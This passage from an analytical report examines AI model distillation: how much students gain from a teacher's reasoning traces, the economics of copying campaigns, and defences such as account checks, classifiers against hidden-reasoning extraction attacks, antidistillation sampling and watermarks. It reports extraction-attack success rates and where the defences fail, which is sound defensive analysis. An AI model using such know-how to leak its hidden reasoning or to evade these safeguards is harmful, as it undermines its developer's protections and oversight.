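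The table shows percentage scores for R1, three of the students, and GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model without long reasoning traces. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, and MATH is a set of easier problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
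| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek compares the students with other models but doesn't report the students' own scores before training. An older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, tuned for mathematics in the ordinary way, scored 7.9% on AIME, compared with 55.5% for the student of that size. The student's newer starting model may explain part of that difference, but is unlikely to explain much of it.

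The row for reinforcement learning is a better comparison. Guo and colleagues had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learn from its own attempts at maths, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 training steps, with no teacher. It scored 47.0% on AIME, while the student of the same size trained on R1's examples scored 72.6%. The distilled student also scored higher on the other three tests, and the researchers considered distillation much more economical for small models.

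The traces probably help because they contain much more to learn from. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number of at most three digits, so an example without working gives the student very little to predict. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's examples average around 5,000 tokens. Much of that would be R1 breaking a problem into parts, trying an approach, finding a mistake and going back, and the student can learn from all of it.

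At that length, the set is about 4 billion tokens. If an outsider could buy it from a commercial teacher at $15 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier for the large campaigns, it would cost about $60,000.

How good the copies look depends a lot on the subject. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at mathematics but was well behind it in science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its AIME mathematics score would have been a poor guide for a business that wanted a cheap general assistant.

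The starting model also mattered. A student built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen student, which had fewer than half as many parameters.

### Full traces and summaries compared

Anyone could read R1's traces, whereas OpenAI shows its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much this difference matters to a copier. The figures below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

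The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that customers see and the other on the full traces. Both students then received light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

OpenAI gave the students two cybersecurity tests before and after this last stage. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs inside web browsers. The table shows percentage scores with each student allowed the longest reasoning tested, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

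| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

After both stages, the student that saw the full traces scored 37% higher than the other student on ExploitBench and 25% higher on SEC-bench Pro. This is the most direct measurement so far of how the form of an output changes its training value. The use value barely changes, because a customer who wants a program repaired gets the same repair with full or summarized reasoning. The difference in training value is large enough to explain why the operators of the July campaign wanted the hidden reasoning.

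The full traces didn't always help. When OpenAI limited the students' reasoning to about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. This is probably because the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens, while the other reached its answers sooner. Long reasoning is expensive to run, so a copier planning to sell quick, cheap answers might prefer the summaries.

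It is also unclear how much of the advantage would survive longer reinforcement learning. After the light round of reinforcement learning, the gap narrowed on SEC-bench Pro, where the student trained on summaries gained 29.1 points and the other student gained 25.1, but it widened on ExploitBench. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that with further reinforcement learning, approximate traces can improve a student's reasoning as much as full ones.

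OpenAI still concluded that protecting the full traces limits how much ability a copier can transfer. These results come from one starting model and two tests in a single field, so it would help to repeat the comparison with other student models and training methods, which OpenAI plans to do.

### How much computing a copy saves

Test scores measure how close a student comes to its teacher, but not how much computing the copier would have needed to get there alone. Epoch AI tried to estimate this for R1's students by working out how much initial training an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. By its estimate, an ordinary model would need several times as much computing to match the students on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude more (at least a hundredfold) on MATH.

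Epoch AI was suspicious of such a large difference between two tests of the same distilled models. If a copy performs like a model with a hundred times as much training on one test, but only a few times as much on another, the larger number reflects the test more than the copy's ability. Developers can also tune a distilled model for particular tests, and it may then do less well elsewhere.

Epoch AI looked for models that had kept their abilities across many subjects. It found that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

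Its other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distilled from larger ones. Their speed suggests that they may have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But voters can make the same mistakes as the raters of 2023, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of knowledge, as the first copies of ChatGPT did.

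Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving on these cases. Savings on one narrow skill could be much greater. There also seems to be a limit to how small a broad copy can be. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

R1's best Qwen student is less of an exception to this than it looks. It has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, but it uses nearly all of its 32 billion for each token, while R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. The student therefore needs much less memory than R1, but not much less computation per token.

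In its notes, Epoch AI treats R1's students as having learned from R1's full probabilities for every token, which usually only the model's owner can see, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. If their description is right, an outsider with R1's traces could have trained the same students.

A copy can be worth making even if its quality is capped well below the teacher's. Suppose the illustrative copiers from earlier could never exceed 60% of the teacher's quality, however many exchanges they bought. With R at $50 million, the text copier's surplus would fall from $46.7 million to about $27.1 million, and the video copier's from $27.3 million to $11.4 million. After $25 million of fixed costs and expected loss, the text copier would still gain about $2 million, but the video copier would lose about $14 million.

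That calculation assumes that customers pay in proportion to quality, which is doubtful. A company that needs working software may pay nothing for a model that often writes faulty code. Customers who judge a model by its tone may pay full price for a poor copy, at least until they notice the errors.

### Why outsiders can't measure a laboratory's gain

The copies described so far came from researchers who published what they did, or from companies that shared results about their own models. But according to CNAS, measuring what a company such as Moonshot or MiniMax gained from Claude's outputs would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without.

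To run such a study, an outsider would need the company's starting model, the rest of its training data and the distilled exchanges, and has none of them. The exchanges alone are spread across the records of several American companies. CNAS estimates that training runs on the necessary scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it cites a projection that they will pass $1 billion in 2027. Copiers would probably have moved on to other methods by the time anyone finished the study. Findings about fine-tuning on reasoning traces, for example, might not apply to a copier that used the teacher to grade long programming tasks.

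Comparing finished models doesn't establish which skills are easier to copy. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because copiers can extract scientific and programming skills more easily. But CNAS points out that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had spent their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

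Without a second training run as a control, a before-and-after comparison can wrongly credit the teacher for a student's improvement. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American open model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stronger Chinese model, and its financial reasoning improved. Another student, trained on outputs from its own starting model, reached the same score. The improvement came from practising the right kind of task, and the stronger teacher added nothing measurable.

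Yu and colleagues also tested whether the student had learned the teacher's censorship. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched questions about other subjects, but its students stayed at the level of the original American model. Gudibande and colleagues, however, found that copies of ChatGPT learned to refuse toxic requests as it does. The two results are compatible if students mainly learn behaviour that appears in their examples, since ChatGPT's conversations included refusals and finance exercises rarely involve Chinese politics.

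A developer can run small versions of the missing experiment on its own models, as OpenAI did with its two student models. The Chinese developers may well have done the same when deciding how many exchanges to buy, but they have no obvious reason to publish the results. If distillation helped a lot, publishing would confirm the American accusations, and if it didn't, few people in Washington would believe them.

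### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

The strongest claim comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, who call distillation the "critical core" of the six Chinese companies' development. They say it has significantly cut the time and money these companies need to train a leading model. They infer its central role from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication.

The scale of the copying is good evidence that the companies wanted the outputs, but poor evidence of what they gained, because text exchanges cost so little. The copiers' efforts to avoid detection are slightly better evidence of what they gained, because they also put their accounts and reputations at risk.

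In a memorandum of 23 April, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), the White House had described the results more modestly. It said that copies made without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on selected tests, at a fraction of the cost. Gudibande and colleagues found something similar in 2023.

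Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months before the memorandum but no longer always holds, and gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If a Chinese model does beat its supposed teachers at something, its developer must have added something beyond imitation, probably through reinforcement learning, because a model that only imitates is unlikely to get much beyond its teacher. It is still unclear how much the copied outputs helped the model reach the point where reinforcement learning could take over.

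Lambert argues that distillation helps mostly at that early stage, and that it has accounted for less of the final result as developers have expanded the reinforcement learning that follows. Beren also sees distillation as most useful early on, and says that the real leaps in ability come from reinforcement learning. Adding another model's outputs during reinforcement learning can even do harm, because they are unlike anything the student would have produced.

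Both think distillation has some use. Lambert expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, and gives a physics test called CritPt as an example. He wrote in Interconnects that the benefits are "very jagged" and that a developer without its own training methods for some skill could get "massive performance boosts" from a small amount of a leading model's data.

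Lambert and Beren both work for organisations that train models partly on other models' outputs, so they know from experience what such data can do, but they also have some interest in presenting the practice as ordinary. Their experience comes mostly from open projects and smaller developers, so they can't infer from it what MiniMax did with 13 million exchanges.

CNAS answers the argument about stages by arguing that a student model that starts with better examples can solve more problems in reinforcement learning. It then has more successes to learn from, so its head start may grow. The developer can also use the improved model to produce data for the next one. If CNAS is right, distilled data could be a small part of the training and still account for much of the result.

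OpenAI's experiment gives this argument some support. The student with the better examples was still ahead on both tests after a light round of reinforcement learning, though its lead grew on only one test.

In DeepSeek's own results, however, starting examples and later training stages added little to a large model's reasoning but a lot to its value as a product. R1-Zero, the early model that DeepSeek trained without a teacher's examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. The finished R1, which had starting examples and several more stages of training, scored 79.8%. R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA, with 75.8% to R1's 71.5%. R1 was much better at following instructions, scoring 83.3% on one test to R1-Zero's 46.6%.

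Even R1-Zero may have learned something from American models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its underlying model was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the underlying model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They say they didn't deliberately add such material in the last phase of that initial training. There is now so much generated text on the web that a developer would find it difficult to avoid rivals' outputs entirely.

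CNAS also notes that China's industry for expert-written training data is small, and suggests that developers there depend on American models instead. The small industry is equally consistent with Beren's view that developers chose model outputs because they were cheaper, and could turn to experts if they had to. The two accounts differ on what would happen if developers lost access to the outputs, but nobody has yet been able to cut off access for long enough to find out.

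Other studies address whether Chinese developers have used American outputs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that tests by Chinese academics indicated that Chinese models had learned from Western ones. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of the words that different models overuse, which seems to show that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust this method, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. This kind of evidence can identify which model was copied, but it doesn't measure how much the other model learned from it.

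Lambert objects that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to affect Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the release dates offer some support. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. In that time, Moonshot would have had to collect exchanges with Fable 5, filter them, fine-tune Kimi K3 on them and complete any reinforcement learning that followed.

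That isn't impossible, since Moonshot could have added a late round of fine-tuning, but it leaves very little time for Fable 5 to have been a major influence. The objection applies only to Fable 5, though, and the agencies' list for Moonshot includes several Claude and GPT models that came out much earlier.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, but this doesn't establish how much distillation helps either. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too. If distillation had become much more effective over that period, we might expect the lag to have shrunk. But without distillation, American developers might have pulled further ahead, especially since export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

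## What can developers do to make copying harder?

American developers are trying hard to stop rivals from collecting their models' outputs, though they can't measure exactly how much the rivals gain from them. OpenAI has urged the US government to act against distillation. On 23 July 2026, about three weeks into the campaign to obtain OpenAI's hidden reasoning, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "in terms of solving it, ultimately, there is a technical question", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). He said OpenAI already had systems to prevent distillation.

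In the earlier model of the copier's decision, identity checks and blocked accounts raise c, the cost of each exchange. Hiding the reasoning or altering the answers raises N, the number of exchanges needed to reach a given quality, or caps the quality the copier can reach. A watermark, a hidden pattern in the outputs, raises the chance that the copier is caught.

Doubling N has the same effect on the copier's budget as doubling the price. With either one doubled, the text copier with R at $50 million would spend about $4.5 million on exchanges instead of $2.7 million, and would reach a quality of 97.6%. Honest customers would pay twice as much if the price doubled, but nothing extra if N did, provided their answers stayed as good. Neither change would stop this copier, whose surplus would fall only from $46.7 million to $44.3 million. The 60% cap on quality considered earlier would reduce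 the surplus much more, to about $27.1 million.

### Making access harder

In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the kinds that copiers had most often opened fraudulently. An identity check adds little work for a customer who opens one account, but a lot for someone who needs 25,000.

An identity check adds a cost to each exchange equal to the cost of an account divided by the number of exchanges the copier gets before losing it. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. At that rate, a check that cost a copier $50 per account (an invented figure) would add 4.3 cents to each exchange, and the text copier's best order would fall from 8.85 million exchanges to about 8.6 million. If the developer also blocked each account after 100 exchanges, the added cost would be 50 cents and the best order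 would fall to 6.9 million. The copier could still afford that, but it would need about 69,000 accounts, and finding that many identities that pass the check might be harder than paying for them.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time, have a similar weakness. The Alibaba accounts averaged about 26 requests a day, so a limit of 100 requests a day would not have affected the average account. A limit of ten a day would have forced the operators to use 64,000 accounts to collect as much in the same time, but it would also have made the service useless to a programmer working with an agent.

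Limits are more practical when ordinary customers need few outputs. Hu and Pang recommend them for image generators, although their student models reached an acceptable standard with about 50,000 pictures. An illustrator might never notice a limit of 1,000 pictures a month, while a copier would need 50 accounts to collect 50,000 in a month. Opening that many accounts would be difficult for someone with one credit card, but hardly an obstacle for a company that has already managed thousands.

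Regional limits are stricter in principle. Anthropic refuses to sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers get round the limit and replace any account that Anthropic bans. The limit may even help copiers to hide. If Qian is right that few of the resellers' customers are AI developers, the limit has led many people who aren't copying models to send their requests through the same accounts as the copiers.

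Access controls may help more by delaying a copier than by raising its costs. In the earlier example, a perfect copy earned $12.5 million a month for four months, until a free model matched it. If blocked accounts delay the copy by one month, R falls from $50 million to $37.5 million and the text copier's surplus falls to about $34.4 million. Doubling the price would reduce the surplus by far less.

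### Spotting a campaign

Developers can rarely identify a copier from a single request. Anthropic describes a typical prompt in which the sender tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning. Any company might send that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest copying. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated patterns, apparently to spread the work evenly and avoid detection.

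Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of training data. Honest customers do some of this too. A business choosing between two models will score the answers of both, and an exam board might have a model grade thousands of essays and explain each mark. The Frontier Model Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge because each of the methods it lists has harmless uses.

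OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). These numbers measure how much work OpenAI is doing, but not how much copying it prevents. If 10,000 accounts had each collected as many exchanges as the average Alibaba account before OpenAI closed them, the copiers would still have 11.5 million exchanges.

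Javaheri and colleagues think that existing methods for recognising groups of related requests probably work only in hindsight. Recognising them in real time would be much more useful, but the developer would have to connect requests from many accounts in different places before answering them. They consider real-time recognition one of the most important areas for further research. It could also help against copiers who use a model to grade their student model's work, which leaves no reasoning trace to protect.

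Developers can connect more of the requests if they share information. Otherwise, a copier who loses an account at one company can use the same payment card at another. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, are sharing information on how to prevent unauthorised distillation. Anthropic also sends technical indicators, which might be internet addresses or payment cards seen in an earlier campaign, to cloud providers and the authorities.

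Sharing doesn't help much with a copier who changes addresses and cards each time, or who buys old exchanges from a reseller. It also spreads mistakes, since a customer whom one company wrongly lists as a copier may have trouble with every company that shares the list.

### Protecting hidden reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace usually makes the copy somewhat worse, as OpenAI's comparison of two student models suggested, but the developer also has to stop customers from getting the model to reveal the trace.

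日本時事新聞 describes how OpenAI protects its model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trains the model on past successful attacks so that it recognises and refuses attempts to extract its reasoning but still answers ordinary requests for an explanation. A separate classifier checks requests for such attempts, and another checks answers for leaks. The API also ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if somebody changes an earlier message.

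These changes followed the July campaign. OpenAI says the campaign's operators obtained the reasoning without breaking the encryption, getting into a database or directly accessing customers' stored conversations.

OpenAI then tested the new safeguards with automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies and had access only to what an outside customer would see. The table gives the average success rates that webindia123 and 日本時事新聞 report.

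| Reasoning targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A copier would use whichever request works best. On GPT-6 Astra that was an earlier request, with a success rate of 54.0%, and on GPT-6.2 Astra it is the current request, with 0.9%. The best average success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, not the 270 implied by the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% reported in the headlines. If each attempt cost 30 cents, a stolen trace would have cost about 56 cents before and would cost about $33 now. A set of 800,000, the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1's students, would go from about $440,000 to nearly $27 million, which would put off many copiers.

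The averages may overstate how well the new safeguards work. OpenAI used six attacking models, and a real copier would use only the most successful one. If each made the same number of attempts, one of them could have succeeded as often as 5.4% of the time against the current request while the rest failed every time. The copier in the example would then pay about $5.60 per trace. OpenAI also ran the test on its own models, and the two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so some of the improvement may come from the model. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra as well.

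More generally, Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains the student further.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence from real traffic suggesting that copiers were collecting about 90 to 99% less data. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that copiers extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The two ranges are equivalent, but a fall in reasoning tokens doesn't mean that copiers collect fewer finished programs. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some copiers have switched to a method it can't see, the measured amount will fall even if the real amount doesn't.

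Some defences also withhold the answer. Javaheri and colleagues mention safeguards that stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions. These reportedly stopped a rival from using Fable to improve its own model's cybersecurity skills. They consider the trade-off sensible for a dangerous subject. It would make no sense for programming in general, because developers would be refusing to sell what most copiers and many customers want.

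### Answers that harm a student

A more ambitious defence lets the customer see the reasoning but makes it bad training material. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which changes how the teacher model chooses its tokens. Often several tokens would be acceptable, so the developer can favour those that would most harm the performance of a student model trained on them.

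To see how, suppose the student has parameters θ and makes errors on some test, which ℓ(θ) measures. Training on a token y moves the parameters a small step in the direction that makes y more likely. That step changes the student's errors by an amount roughly proportional to

H(y) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(y; θ)

Here p(y; θ) is the student's probability for the token, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. If H(y) is positive, the changes that make y more likely also make the errors worse, so the student loses by learning it. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

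exp(log p_T(y)/τ + λH(y))

where p_T(y) is the teacher's own probability for y, τ controls how varied its choices are and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero the teacher writes normally.

The developer doesn't know the copier's student, so it has to calculate H with a small model of its own as a stand-in. Calculating H(y) separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the developer makes a slightly damaged version of the stand-in by moving its parameters a tiny distance ε along ∇ℓ(θ). The difference between the log-probabilities that the damaged and undamaged versions give a token, divided by ε, is approximately H(y). The developer only has to damage the stand-in once, and can then run both versions alongside the teacher to estimate H(y) for all the tokens together.

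The next table shows the effect on a choice between three tokens, with invented numbers and τ set to 1.

| Token | Teacher's own probability | H | Probability with λ = 0.5 | Probability with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −1 | 32% | 12% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 44% | 46% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 24% | 42% |

At λ = 1 the teacher chooses A, the token it would normally be most likely to choose, only 12% of the time. This does no harm if B and C are other ways of saying the same thing, but if A is the correct next step in a calculation, the teacher will usually get the calculation wrong.

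Javaheri and colleagues tried the method at three strengths on a small teacher, which lowered its performance by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%. A teacher that normally solved 80% of problems would solve 72%, 56% or 11%. They think even the smallest loss would probably be too much for a company to accept. Customers who compare models before buying would immediately notice a drop from 80% to 72%.

The developer also has to decide in advance which skill to protect, because H depends on the test chosen for ℓ. Tokens that worsen a student's mathematics may not affect its programming. The tokens may also do less harm than calculated if the student is built very differently from the stand-in.

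A less disruptive alternative is to let the teacher finish, then have a model rewrite its reasoning while keeping the answer correct. In some tests this weakened students without making the teacher less accurate, but in others paraphrasing hardly affected the students.

The developer can also alter only the answers to suspicious requests, which spares most customers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tests how well this works when detection is imperfect. The researchers altered the style of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the teacher's answers and trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-mini, on each mixture. With up to half of the answers altered, the students did about as well on two sets of maths problems as with none altered. Their scores fell markedly only at 75% and above, and the smaller student's scores fell more.

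A developer would therefore have to recognise most of a copier's requests before altering the answers did much, and by then it could simply block the accounts. However, a blocked copier opens another account, while one that gets altered answers may not find out until it has trained on them and wasted computing power and perhaps weeks of work. An honest customer who triggers the defence by mistake won't find out either, which makes altering answers much harder to justify.

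### Spoiling pictures

The generators that Hu and Pang studied turn lists of numbers into pictures, so a copier can get a representative collection of pictures by drawing many random lists. In one of their defences, the service blends pairs of lists and makes pictures from the blends, so the pictures are more alike and show less of the generator's full range. A variant blends the lists along recognisable features of the picture.

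The other defences alter the finished picture by filtering it, compressing it, or adding noise that is either random or designed to mislead a neural network. Student models trained on the altered pictures produced images less like the original photographs than students trained on the same number of unaltered pictures did.

Blending doesn't suit today's image generators very well, because somebody who asks for a violin beside two pairs of chopsticks will notice if the service supplies something closer to its previous picture. Noise and compression make every picture less useful, and a customer who pays 13.4 cents for the best quality is unlikely to accept that. Hu and Pang's defences are better suited to an owner who publishes sample pictures to advertise a generator and wants to make them less useful for training.

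### A mark that survives training

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove that it happened. Like antidistillation sampling, text watermarking alters which tokens the model chooses, but it affects the answers much less.

In a common watermark design, a secret key and the last few tokens of the text divide the vocabulary into two groups, called green and red. The division changes with every new token and looks random to anyone without the key. The model slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before it picks one. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in ordinary text will be green by chance, and marked text will contain noticeably more. The mark is strongest in prose, where many words could fit, and weak in code or arithmetic, where often only one token is right.

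Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on marked text acquires a weak version of the same preference, an effect they call radioactivity. Without access to the key, the student learns that some tokens, the green ones, are slightly more common after certain short sequences than in unmarked text.

To test a suspect model, the owner has it produce N tokens and uses the key to count the number that are green, G. If green tokens make up a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the model has never seen marked text, G should be close to γN. The owner can measure the difference in standard deviations:

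z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is one half and a student picks green tokens 50.5% of the time, a figure invented for illustration. In 10,000 tokens, the owner would expect to find 5,050 green ones instead of 5,000. That excess is only one standard deviation, and a model not trained on the owner's outputs would produce at least as many green tokens about one time in six. In a million tokens, the excess would be 5,000, or ten standard deviations, which would essentially never happen by chance. At $15 per million tokens, the owner could run the million-token test through the suspect's API for $15.

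The test should count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once, because the green tokens in a phrase that a model repeats 100 times aren't 100 separate pieces of evidence. It should also leave out anything the model copied from a marked prompt. The owner can make the test more sensitive by concentrating on sequences that occur in the answers it sold, because the student could only have learned the preference from those sequences. A suspect model with published parameters is easier to test, since the owner can read its probabilities directly.

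Diluting the marked text weakens the trace. If the marked text makes up only a tenth of the training set and the excess shrinks in proportion, the student in the example would pick green tokens 50.05% of the time. An excess ten times smaller takes 100 times as many tokens to detect with the same confidence, so the test would need 100 million tokens instead of a million and would cost $1,500. A company that suspects a rival of taking millions of exchanges could easily afford this. In later tests, marks put into rewritten reasoning traces also left a reliable signal in the students, with almost no false alarms.

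A positive result shows what the model learned from but not how its developer got the text, as with the Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude. If a popular model marked everything it wrote, the mark would soon be all over the web, and every new model might carry a trace of it. To connect the trace to a particular campaign, the owner could use a different key to mark the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. A match with that key would point to those answers.

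Watermarks also can't help with copying from before the developer introduced them. Javaheri and colleagues warn that methods that rely on subtle patterns in text tend to be fragile.

A fingerprint works on the same principle but uses a few distinctive answers instead of a faint pattern throughout. The developer trains the model to answer an obscure question in a particular way, then later asks the suspected copy the same question. A matching answer can be convincing evidence of copying if it is strange enough. However, the copier must have collected that exchange or something close to it, and a copier who asks only for programs probably never will. The Chinese models that call themselves Claude may have an accidental fingerprint.

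### Marks in pictures, sound and video

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph of text, because it contains millions of numbers and the eye doesn't notice small changes to them. Google adds a watermark called SynthID, which people can't see or hear, to pictures, sound and video from its models. In video, the watermark runs through the frames. Some developers also attach a signed label recording which model made the file. A label is easier to read than a watermark, but websites often remove it when they process the file.

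These marks are mostly used to identify generated media, but they also help an owner recognise its model's outputs in somebody else's training set. That would be easy with the public datasets of GPT-4o's pictures. If a company keeps its training set private, the owner can examine only the pictures that the student model generates.

A student is less certain to inherit the mark from pictures than from text. Hu and Pang's students picked up how their teacher's pictures differed from real photographs, so a student could well pick up a consistent mark too. But many image generators learn from a compressed version of each picture, and the compression may remove details too faint for people to see. A developer who wants radioactive pictures would have to design the mark to survive compression and test whether students inherit it.

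If a trace does survive, the owner can detect it with the same kind of statistics. Suppose the detector mistakenly flags 1% of unmarked clips but flags 3% of the suspect model's clips. In 1,000 of the model's clips, it would flag about 30 instead of the ten expected by chance, a difference of more than six standard deviations. At $3.20 per clip, the test would cost $3,200. That's much more than the $15 test for text, but only 1% of the $320,000 a copier would pay for 100,000 clips.

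### What honest customers pay

Toner (2026) told the Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. If companies get this balance wrong, they mainly hurt customers who have never trained a model.

Anthropic says its new safeguards wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A programmer whose agent sends 1,000 requests a day could still lose up to one a day on average. If one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 990 requests from copiers and 999 from honest customers in every million. About half of the requests it stops will then be legitimate, even though it classifies 99.9% of all requests correctly. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic charges for the requests it stops and acknowledges this as a drawback. OpenAI hasn't published how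 often its own safeguards wrongly stop requests.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have to change their software as well. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting down the results of earlier steps. With the new models, this makes the API discard the reasoning that came after the edit. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool. It also requires companies that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval first, which may make it harder for small resellers to get started.

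Customers also lose access to the full reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and someone watching it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important. A summary helps only if it includes the step where the agent went wrong. However, Javaheri and colleagues mention reports that summaries keep models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning, so some customers may be safer with summaries.

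These measures also reduce customers' privacy, which is harder to quantify. To find a copier who spreads requests over hundreds of accounts, a developer has to compare many customers' requests, and OpenAI uses human reviewers as part of this process. Identity checks require customers to hand over documents, and developers that share indicators may pass a customer's address or payment details to a company the customer has never dealt with. A law firm or a hospital may reasonably object to all of this, but a promise not to inspect its exchanges would appeal just as much to a copier.

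Competition limits how much any developer can protect its model. Javaheri and colleagues expect customers to prefer a better model with weaker defences to one that is well protected but harder to use. If a developer makes customers prove their identity, rewrite their software and accept a few legitimate requests being blocked, it is relying on its model being good enough to keep them.

Developers could make copying less profitable by cutting prices, which customers would welcome. At the same July briefing, Brockman said OpenAI's goal was to offer the cheapest model for any task, with the help of its own chips and data centres, though he was talking about Chinese competition rather than copying. If OpenAI's prices halved, the text copier might pay 15 cents per exchange instead of 30, but R might fall by more than half, from $50 million to $20 million, because the cost of running the copy wouldn't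 fall with the price. The copier's surplus would then be about $18.4 million, too little to cover the $25 million of fixed costs and expected loss assumed earlier.

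## Are developers' objections to copying sound?

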